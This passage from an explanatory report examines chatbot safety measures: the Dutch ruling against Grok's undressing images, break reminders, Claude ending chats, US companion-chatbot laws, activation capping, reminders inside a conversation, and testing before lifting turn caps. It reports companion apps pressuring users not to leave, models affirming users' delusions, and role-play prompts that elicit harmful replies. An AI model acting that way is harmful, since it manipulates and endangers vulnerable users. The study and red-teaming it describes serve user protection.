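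A Dutch court went further. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online abuse, sued X and xAI in February. The companies answered that they had tightened their safeguards in January, that they could not prevent all abuse, and that the court should not penalise them for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). But Offlimits had used Grok to make a video of an undressed person shortly before the March hearing, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026).

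On 26 March the court ruled that the companies had not shown that their measures were effective. It prohibited them from generating images that undress people who live in the Netherlands without those people's explicit consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material there. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while users could still make such images with it. The companies would have to pay €100,000 for each day they did not comply, up to €10 million.

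The order covers what Grok can produce, so announcing another filter would not satisfy it if Grok could still produce the images. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order in effect applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in photos live. This is the winning side's interpretation, but the practical point is sound, since a block based on the user's location would not protect a Dutch woman whose photo someone uploads from another country.

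In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised images were still on Grok's platform. Images can stay online long after a company blocks the ability that made them, so the report is evidence of poor removal but not necessarily of continued generation. An EU-wide ban on AI tools that undress people without their consent took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve more than vigorous enforcement of existing ones would.

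### Checking every route, and what comes back

The case for withdrawing one ability is that it can stop a specific harm immediately, whatever the model could still do. Grok provides good support for this. Reuters measured how often Grok complied with a request, but the total number of images also depends on how many requests people make:

images = Σ (requests through route i) × (share fulfilled on route i)

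Suppose 90% of requests came through Grok's public account and Grok complied equally often on every route (the figures are invented). Blocking the public account would remove 90% of the images, even though a test in a private chat would show no improvement. If a third of the blocked requests then moved to private chats, 40% of the images would remain. The public account also did harm by publishing the images on the network where the victims had posted their photos. Ending that was worthwhile even for a victim whose photo someone could still misuse in private.

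The same calculation shows why a company should not stop there. When one route closes, requests through another can rise quickly, and the company controls only the share of them that its chatbot fulfils. Even one image of child abuse is serious, so a large fall in the total is not enough.

To check whether an ability has been withdrawn, a tester therefore needs to list every way to reach it, including each app, website and API, each kind of account, and each country where the rules differ. The tester sends the same requests through all of them and reports each result separately. Averaging the results would have hidden the difference between Grok's public account and its private chats.

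The tester should repeat the requests when the ability returns, because by then most reporters and regulators have moved on, and a company that has changed nothing may face no immediate criticism. The kind of evidence that is useful differs by case.

| Product | Routes to check | Evidence to ask for before the ability returns |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Free and paid accounts, old and new users | How many minors still pass the age checks |
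| Gemini | The app and any other product with the same image model or tuning | Rates of wrong pictures and needless refusals on fixed requests |
| Grok | The public account, Grok in X, the standalone app and the website, in several countries | The share of sexualised edits refused on every route |

Changing the model is not always the right condition for restoring an ability. The Italian authority's concern about Replika depended on the user's age, as did the concern about flirtatious replies from Character.AI's characters, so better age checks could address it without retraining. Grok's sexualised edits are harmful whoever asks for them, so Grok needs a model or filter that refuses such requests.

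## Using milder limits: break reminders, time limits and chats the model can end

A company can interrupt long conversations without forbidding them. It can suggest a break, limit the hours a person spends chatting, or let the model close a conversation that has become abusive. New York and California have written some of these measures into law. Most of these limits leave the conversation history in place, so a user who carries on gets replies based on the same context.

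### Reminders to take a break

On 4 August 2025 OpenAI began showing reminders during long ChatGPT sessions. In the pop-up, pictured in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI tells users they have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Neither of the two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", offers to end the conversation. OpenAI did not say how long a session had to last before the reminder appeared, but said it would keep adjusting the timing.

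In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A reminder might help with dependency by getting the user away from the screen, but it does not help the model recognise delusion, because the pop-up does not change the model's input.

With the illustrative failure rates used earlier for turn caps, a 50-turn conversation has 5.5 expected bad replies, 4.5 of them after turn 20. Suppose a reminder appears at turn 20 and a share q of users stop for good. The expected number of bad replies is then

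5.5 − 4.5q

If 10% of users stop, the number falls by only 8%, to 5.05. A cap that clears the history every 20 turns would reduce it to 2.4, even if everyone used all 50 turns. The reminder would have to persuade 69% of users to stop to match that. Users who take a break and reopen the same conversation don't count as stopping, because they resume at turn 21, where the rate is 15%.

The calculation leaves out what happens during the break. Someone who has spent the evening discussing a theory about simulated reality might eat, sleep or talk to a friend, and come back less convinced. If the main harm is lost sleep, going to bed helps regardless of what the chatbot would have written next.

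Reminders also come too late when a chatbot misbehaves early in a conversation. When ParentsTogether Action tested Character.AI, the app already showed users a notice after an hour. At the rate the researchers logged harmful interactions, they would have had about 13 before the first notice was due.

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, combines break reminders with other measures. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. An adult placed there by mistake can leave by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). Teenagers also see cues that ChatGPT is an AI, and parents who have linked their accounts can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is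 unavailable. OpenAI did not announce a daily time limit or say how often the reminders appear.

The version also has rules against replies that use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that ChatGPT has feelings. If the model follows these rules, they could prevent harm from the first turn, which a break reminder cannot do.

### Chats that Claude can end

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says the company developed the feature mainly through its work on AI welfare, the question of whether a model could have interests that matter morally. Anthropic is highly uncertain about the answer and sees the feature as a precaution that is easy to implement. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, it observed what it called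 "apparent distress" in the model when users sought harmful content. In simulated conversations, the model also tended to end harmful exchanges when it could.

Anthropic directs Claude to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user explicitly asks. Claude is not supposed to end a chat if users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Most people will never encounter the feature. A reporter tried to trigger it for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, but the model kept chatting.

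After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it but can start another immediately. The user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, which Anthropic allows so that people don't lose long conversations they value. Editing a late message restores almost all of the context, so ending a chat can remove much less of the history than a turn cap does.

The chat-ending feature is a poor remedy for a chatbot that has gone wrong, because it relies on the model's judgement. It is meant to end chats with users who persist with abuse or harmful requests. In the scripted conversation with Lee, the delusional user was friendly and the chatbot had joined in, so there was no abuse to trigger an ending.

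The exception for imminent risk is sensible, since ending a chat with a suicidal person could be disastrous. But it means that someone in crisis may stay in a very long conversation, where some models' safeguards are weaker. A company worried about this could have a separate system monitor the conversation and add a fresh safety instruction to the context, without ending the chat.

### Three-hour reminders in New York and California

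New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours during it. The law covers users of any age, and the state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

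The New York notice doesn't have to mention a break, but state officials presented it as a way to "interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the state lawmaker Alex Bores argued that people begin to treat an AI as human even when they know it is an AI, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment.

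California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). This applies only to users the company knows are minors, so a 15-year-old who registered as an adult may never get a reminder.

The two states also define companions differently. In New York, a companion must retain information from earlier interactions to personalise later ones, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot with no memory between sessions therefore seems to fall outside the law, however long a session lasts. California's definition covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Both definitions exclude customer-service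 bots.

Three hours is a long time between reminders. Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing Chat lasted two hours and 61 turns, so it would have ended before the first repeat reminder. The heaviest user in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied averaged about 100 turns a day. At Roose's pace, that would take a little over three hours, so the user would see one repeat reminder on an average day if they never paused.

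Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that New York's law does not specify when one interaction ends and another begins. If closing the app for ten minutes starts a new interaction, a person could chat all day without reaching the three-hour mark.

In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed a shorter interval in its draft rules on human-like AI services, with a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

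The GUARD Act, which US senators introduced in October 2025, would go beyond reminders and bar minors from AI companions. Federal policy was still unsettled the following summer. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* described states as acting where Congress had not. In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals to protect children from addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had already passed a rival package that several senators considered too weak.

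### California's time limits for minors

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, a stricter California law that OpenAI supported. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

The law published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies, from 1 July 2027, to limit users under 18 by default to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. A company that does not determine its users' ages must apply the protections to everyone, including adults.

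SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's three-hour reminder. The repeal has no delayed date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law will require a break reminder for the six months after that. SB 1119 requires usage reminders from July 2027 but doesn't say how often they must appear.

| Law | Users covered | Main requirement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | All ages | Notice every three hours that the companion is not human | Since November 2025 |
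| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | 2026 only |
| California, SB 1119 | Under 18, or everyone if the company does not determine ages | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | From July 2027 |

The limits apply to time rather than turns. An hour at Roose's pace is about 30 turns, which was Bing Chat's session cap in June 2023. Someone who types faster or sends shorter messages would fit more turns into the hour.

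A child's age may determine whether the next session begins with an empty history. SB 1119 turns off "persistent conversational memory", the use of earlier conversations in later ones, by default. For 16- and 17-year-olds, it exempts stored conversations that the user chooses to continue, as long as the company does not use them to build a lasting profile. A 17-year-old could therefore stop at turn 30 and resume at turn 31 the next day, with all the earlier messages still in context. Character.AI's temporary two-hour daily limit had the same weakness if users could reopen their old chats.

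The law has no such exemption for children under 16. Companies may therefore have to start each child's session with an empty history, which would turn the hourly limit into a session cap measured in time. Information needed for a child's safety doesn't count as memory, so a company could still carry warning signs over to the next session.

Under the law, a company may leave memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective controls, such as "limits on multiturn conversations", to keep its safety measures from degrading. The experiments with Lee suggest that turn caps will suit some models better than others.

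The daily limit covers all the companion chatbots one company controls, but not those of its competitors. A teenager who uses up two hours on one company's apps can spend another two on a competitor's.

### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

SB 1119 also requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps responded to a user saying goodbye and found that some regularly discouraged the user from leaving.

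The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on real companion apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app, using fresh conversations or new accounts, and two coders judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The researchers call these "real farewells" in the paper's summary, but GPT-4o sent them, not human users.

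| App | Replies that used emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% for the five apps other than Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that leaving would hurt the companion and describing the companion as physically holding the user back.

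All of this happened at the fifth turn of a new conversation, so a five-turn cap would not have prevented it. The audit does not show whether the companies intended these replies. On apps with many characters, a character's description or the model's training could have produced them. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can avoid them.

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 adults to find out whether such replies keep people talking. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

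| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
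| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies made people stay longer and write more. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led people to answer the others. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, people said again that they wanted to leave.

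The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect because the ordinary farewell politely closed the conversation, while participants offered one more thing had to reply to learn what it was. The increases are also small in absolute terms, averaging about 45 seconds across the five replies. In three other collections of chats, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations. If chatbots responded to 37.4% of those goodbyes with pressure, the average conversation would grow by two to four seconds.

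That average may understate the problem for heavy users. People said goodbye more often in longer conversations, and in more than half of the most engaged ones. Participants had also known Jessie for only 15 minutes, so they had no relationship to lose by leaving. In another experiment, though, the "one more thing" reply was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not need a long history to work.

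User complaints may not be enough to stop the practice. The reply that kept people in the chat longest did not make them significantly more likely to say they would quit the app, whereas begging or grabbing the user's arm did. A company that removed only the replies users disliked would therefore keep the most effective one.

A companion character that pressures users to stay works against a break reminder on the same screen. The reminder might suggest a break after an hour, but when the user says goodbye, the character might say it has been wanting to tell them something. A company that adds break reminders should therefore test how its own characters respond to goodbyes, and correct any that pressure users to stay.

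### Evidence on whether interruptions help

The farewell experiments show that a single message can change how long people stay, but the messages tested kept people talking. They don't show that a reminder can persuade people to leave, or that leaving makes them better off. OpenAI reported no trial of its break reminders when it announced them, and the New York and California laws cite none for their three-hour intervals.

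Reminders that a companion is not human could hurt some users. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which talking with an AI companion eased loneliness because people felt heard. A reminder could take away that comfort without giving a lonely person anyone else to talk to. As Bores acknowledged, people usually know they are talking to an AI, so the reminder may cause pain without telling them anything new.

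The notice could also change the conversation by prompting the user to ask the companion whether it is real, which is one of the subjects that drew models out of character in *The Assistant Axis*. But some people come to believe that a chatbot is conscious, and they may need the reminder most. Nobody can tell from these arguments alone whether the notices do more good than harm.

Suggesting a break avoids part of this risk because it doesn't mention that the companion is a chatbot. Time limits may still let companions reduce loneliness. Participants in the loneliness study talked with their companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, so people do not seem to need hours of conversation to feel less lonely.

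A company could test reminders by randomly dividing adult users into three groups after an hour of chatting. One group would see nothing, another a suggestion to take a break, and the third the same suggestion plus a statement that the chatbot is not human. The company would record who stopped and who returned to the same conversation later that day, then ask users about sleep and loneliness over the following weeks. If 10% of people normally stop around then, detecting a rise to 12% would take about 3,800 users per group. A large service could recruit that many in a day, though measuring effects on loneliness would take longer and probably need more people.

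The trial could also include a fourth group, whose reminder had a button to start a new chat. With the illustrative rates, a user who pressed it at turn 20 and continued for another 30 turns would get an average of 3.5 bad replies instead of 5.5.

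## Changing the model and deciding when to lift a cap

A turn cap becomes unnecessary once the chatbot replies acceptably in conversations longer than the cap allows. A company can work towards this by retraining the model, adjusting its internal state while it runs, or adding text during a conversation. These methods change the chatbot's replies, so they can still help when a user pastes an old conversation into a new session.

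### Activation capping

In *The Assistant Axis*, the researchers found a direction in a model's activations that shows how close the model is to its usual state as an assistant. They then used that direction to keep the model from moving too far away, a method they call activation capping. Despite the name, the version they tested sets a minimum. At certain layers (stages of the model's calculation), the software replaces the activations h with

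h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h extends along it, and τ is the minimum allowed. If ⟨h, v⟩ is at least τ, the second term is zero and h stays the same. If it is lower, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

A real layer has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose h = (1, 4), v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5. Then ⟨h, v⟩ = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8, which is 1.2 below τ. The formula adds 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8), so h becomes (1.72, 4.96) and ⟨h, v⟩ rises to 5. The part of h at right angles to v does not change, so most of the information about the reply's subject can survive.

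The researchers set τ close to the model's average value when it acts as an assistant. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave both models 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful request with an instruction to play a character likely to comply. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% and did not lower the models' scores on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

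Many harmful replies remained. Without capping, prompts designed to elicit them succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the paper's three models, so a 60% cut would leave success rates of 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the best of many settings using the same tests they report, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new prompts.

The role-play test used single prompts, so it provides little evidence about long conversations. To examine those, the researchers replayed four conversations with capping, keeping the user's messages the same. Three of the original conversations had drifted gradually. In one, a user who believed he was discovering a new theory of AI sentience mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen originally told him he was not losing touch with reality, but with capping it stopped reinforcing the belief. In another, Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave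 the world behind, while the capped version treated the message as a sign of serious distress. Four conversations are too few to estimate a failure rate, and because the user's messages were fixed, the replays don't show how a person would have responded to the more cautious replies.

Activation capping lowers the probability of a harmful reply in a given context, as retraining can, but it does not change the weights, so anyone who runs the same weights without the capping code gets the old behaviour back. Unlike a turn cap, it works from the first message, and users cannot avoid it by rebuilding a conversation.

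The method requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through an API cannot add it. The researchers say that using it in a real product is still an open challenge. It may also work badly for products like Character.AI, whose users want the model to play other characters. Pulling the model strongly towards its assistant persona could make those characters all sound alike. However, the capped Qwen would still play a broker of insider information, though it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

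### Reminders during a conversation

Adding a reminder to the context is easier than changing activations, and it works with any model. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a study by Liu, Zheng and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested reminders with nine simulated users. Each had three 12-turn conversations with a chatbot: one with prompts at intervals to keep the chatbot grounded, one with a single opening instruction to adopt a safety-minded character, and one with no intervention. Across the 27 conversations, two language models scored how far the chatbot confirmed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

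Regular grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention, but by only 0.03 points compared with the single opening instruction (95% confidence interval from 0.20 points better to 0.18 points worse). In conversations this short, repeating the instruction may add little to giving it once. The experiment cannot show whether this holds after 50 turns, when an opening instruction has had longer to lose its influence.

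The researchers removed the intervention prompts before scoring so that the judges would not know which condition they were reading. But a simple program could still identify the condition from the chatbot's style 56% of the time, against 33% by chance, so the judges may have picked up the same clues.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested the timing and content of reminders in 1,200 conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 from each side. Four language models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 after every four messages.

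With no intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the student gradually stopped showing symptoms. The table shows how each intervention affected the rate of decline after the reminders began.

| What the model received | When | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder of its character | Fixed schedule | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder of its character | When ratings had drifted | 27% |
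| Full description of the character | Fixed schedule | 35% |
| Full description of the character | When ratings had drifted | 38% |
| New instructions about the symptoms that had drifted | When ratings had drifted | 87% |

Sending reminders at signs of drift was not significantly better than sending them on a schedule. It also took more reminders, usually four or five per conversation compared with three on the schedule. What the reminder contained mattered more, but even with specific instructions the average rating fell from 26.6 to 18.9.

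The 87% figure probably overstates how well specific instructions would work elsewhere, because the model that wrote the instructions could see the same symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure success. A company that corrected its chatbot this way would need to check the results with a different measure.

These models were drifting away from an assigned character, whereas a company usually worries about drift away from the default assistant. A reminder might work better for the default character, because training has reinforced it, or worse if the conversation is strongly pushing the model away from it. Leins and colleagues did not test this.

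### Telling the model about signs of delusion

Some interventions tell the model about the user instead of reminding it of its own character. For *AI Psychosis* (2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues trained a classifier to score how closely a message resembled posts from Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations. They built simulated users from real people's posts and had them talk to GPT-5, a Llama model and a Qwen model for 34 turns.

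For simulated users based on frequent posters in those forums, the score rose by about 0.02 per turn on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers gave the chatbot the score of the user's latest message before each reply, the trend reversed in all three models, and the score fell by slightly less than 0.02 per turn. The chatbots became more cautious and stopped elaborating on the users' ideas.

The score measures language rather than belief. The classifier learned to separate posts in those forums from posts about subjects such as cooking and engineering, so a chatbot could lower the score by changing the subject. The users' messages also came from a language model, which may have followed the chatbot's lead more readily than a person with a fixed delusion would.

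Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results from a harder test in *Lost in Delusion*. They created 30 simulated users from features of 40 real cases and ran 16-turn conversations that ended in a crisis, such as thoughts of self-harm. Each user appeared in two versions, one distressed and delusional and one only distressed, so comparing them showed how much the delusion itself affected the replies.

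Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies, so the researchers tested their interventions on the four open-weight models, which confirmed them in 41% to 61%. These models usually detected the user's distress, but some responded to it much less when the user was also delusional. During the crisis, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help in 37.2% of replies when the user was only distressed and in 8.3% when the user was also delusional.

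Asking the models to assess the user's distress before each reply made them less likely to enable harm, but only when the user was not delusional. In those conversations, it multiplied the odds of a more harmful reply by 0.36. With delusional users, the multiplier was 2.69 times as large, or about 0.97, so the odds barely changed. A permanent safety instruction led the models to recommend help more often but did not significantly reduce how often they confirmed delusions.

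Only one method reduced this significantly. The models first assessed whether the user was delusional, then wrote themselves advice on how to respond. But their assessments were often wrong. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged as delusional 62% of messages from users who were only distressed. The separate classifier that Shimgekar and colleagues used might avoid some of these errors, though nobody has tested it on the same conversations.

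Having the models summarise the conversation before replying made them less likely to recommend help. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that the summary repeats the delusion to the model. Softening a turn cap by giving each new session a summary of the last one may cause the same problem. A summary restricted to signs of danger may work better. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, its safety summaries and related training improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

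A company can also move a troubled conversation to another model. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. This requires no new training, but it fails whenever the software doesn't detect those signs.

### What OpenAI reports about its retrained models

OpenAI has published more about long conversations than most developers have. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. But it did not say how long the conversations were or whether the figure refers to replies or whole conversations.

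By 2026 OpenAI was also testing its models against simulated users who adapt to each reply and try to provoke a bad one. The test measures the share of all the model's replies that comply with policy, so an earlier failure lowers the score even if the final answer is good. OpenAI published results from this test in July 2026 with the release of GPT-5.6.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
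|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on mental health but the worst on self-harm, where it failed in 14.4% of replies, about six times as often as GPT-5.4 Thinking. A company that had lifted a cap because of GPT-5.4 Thinking's results would have had good reason to reconsider that decision when it switched to GPT-5.6 Sol.

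The same thing happened with the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI released in ChatGPT the following month. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), compliance in the self-harm conversations was 90.1%, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. The decline was statistically significant, but OpenAI had seen no increase in bad replies when it tested the new model with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy and keep monitoring.

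Both results could be right. The simulated users push the model towards failure, and OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use. A trial with real users better reflects ordinary use but contains few relevant conversations. OpenAI had estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a trial of a million messages would include about 500 of them. The company did not say how large its trial was.

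OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported significant gains in conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message reveals the user's intention. These conversations are a useful test for a company that wants to lift a cap, because the model has to connect what the user has said over several turns. But OpenAI wrote of its separate alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies to conversation length.

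Independent testing supports the claim that models have improved, with some exceptions. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of 77 versions of models from several developers. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes still did badly with role-play and creative writing about suicide. The evaluation used more than a million messages in over 50,000 conversations, an average of about 20 messages or ten turns each, so it provides little evidence about how models behave after fifty turns.

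The result also depends on the test. GPT-5.5 rarely confirmed delusions in the conversations that Aquilina and colleagues simulated, but almost a fifth of its replies failed OpenAI's mental health test. A company cannot rely on another organisation's test or a developer's general figures to decide whether to lift its own cap.

### How to lift a cap

Before testing, the company should decide what counts as a failure and how many failures it will accept. If it sets the threshold afterwards, it will be tempted to choose one the model has met. The definition should cover clear failures, such as encouraging self-harm or endorsing a delusion. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so a 1% threshold would mean little if it depended on such fine judgements.

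The threshold determines how many conversations the test needs. If n independent conversations contain no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. It needs 300 conversations without a failure to show that fewer than 1% go wrong, and 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1% do. If one conversation fails, the 1% threshold requires about 475 conversations in total. These results apply only to conversations like those in the test, so 300 chats about recipes would not show how often the chatbot fails with users in crisis.

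The test should focus on the turns the company is about to allow. Suppose it wants to raise a cap from 10 turns to 20, and the chatbot fails in 1% of replies in the first 10 turns and 5% in the next 10. The average over all 20 turns is 3%, which understates the failure rate in the turns being added.

The test should also concentrate on the topics that caused the trouble. For Bing Chat, these would have included the chatbot's rules, memory and feelings. Companion apps would need to test romance, dependence and role-play about suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a public set of realistic mental health conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, which a company could use alongside its own cases. The test should include some ordinary conversations too, because a model that avoids failure by refusing everything isn't ready either.

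Real conversations are the best starting point for testing a new model. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results. When it checked the method on an older model, the estimated rates of disallowed content typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. But a random sample contains few long or troubled conversations, so a company lifting a cap should select those deliberately.

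An older model wrote the earlier replies in those histories, so the company should also run complete conversations in which the new model writes every reply to a simulated user. These new conversations may reveal a fault that none of the old ones contain. Both tests should include the product's own instructions, filters and memory.

If the model passes, the company can raise the cap in small steps, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat. It can give each increase to a random share of users first and keep the others at the old limit. This test would show whether users with the higher cap get more bad replies in total, and how often the chatbot fails in the added turns.

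Each step must last long enough to produce evidence. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a product with 200,000 weekly users would have 300 such people in a week. If only one in ten of them reaches the new turns, the product would need two million weekly users to observe 300 people there. A small company may never see enough of these conversations and will have to rely mainly on tests.

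To detect a recurrence, the company should have people read a random sample of long conversations, including some that its software did not flag. Complaints are not enough, because users seldom complain about flattery, and someone whose delusion a chatbot affirms may be delighted with it. The company should also decide in advance what failure rate will bring the old cap back, and keep the code so it can restore the cap within minutes. It should repeat the tests when it changes models, since a new model can lose improvements made in an earlier one, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

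### Does a cap delay the repair?

Keeping a cap during this work protects people until a repair succeeds, which may take more than one attempt. It also gives engineers time to test a repair properly, when they might otherwise rush out the first version that seemed to work.

The argument against a cap is that it can take away a company's reasons and means to repair the model. When alarming conversations stop appearing in the news, managers may move the engineers to other work. The company also stops collecting long conversations, so it has no recent ones to replay in tests like OpenAI's.

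Users dislike caps, as Bing Chat's testers did, and this puts some pressure on the company. But those users want a higher cap, which the company can give them without fixing the model. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors created less of this pressure, because regulators and many parents wanted the ban to stay.

There appears to be no study of whether companies with caps fix their models more slowly than companies without them. A comparison would be difficult because the companies that impose caps may be the ones whose models have the worst faults.

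The loss of evidence is the easier objection to answer. A company can keep the conversations from before the cap, with suitable privacy protections, and pay informed adult volunteers to have long conversations with each new version. Neither source fully replaces current use, since old conversations become dated and volunteers are unlikely to be in a real crisis. But leaving the product uncapped to collect better evidence would expose people in crisis to a fault the company already knows about. That risk is unacceptable when the fault could contribute to a death, but if a chatbot merely becomes repetitive after 15 turns, it may be reasonable to leave the cap off and learn from the complaints.

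The loss of pressure to fix the model is harder to deal with, because it depends on what the company wants. The company could publish the failure rate at which it would lift the cap, name the person responsible for the repair, and set a date for reporting the next test results. If the date passed without results, users and regulators would at least know that the temporary cap had become a substitute for fixing the model.
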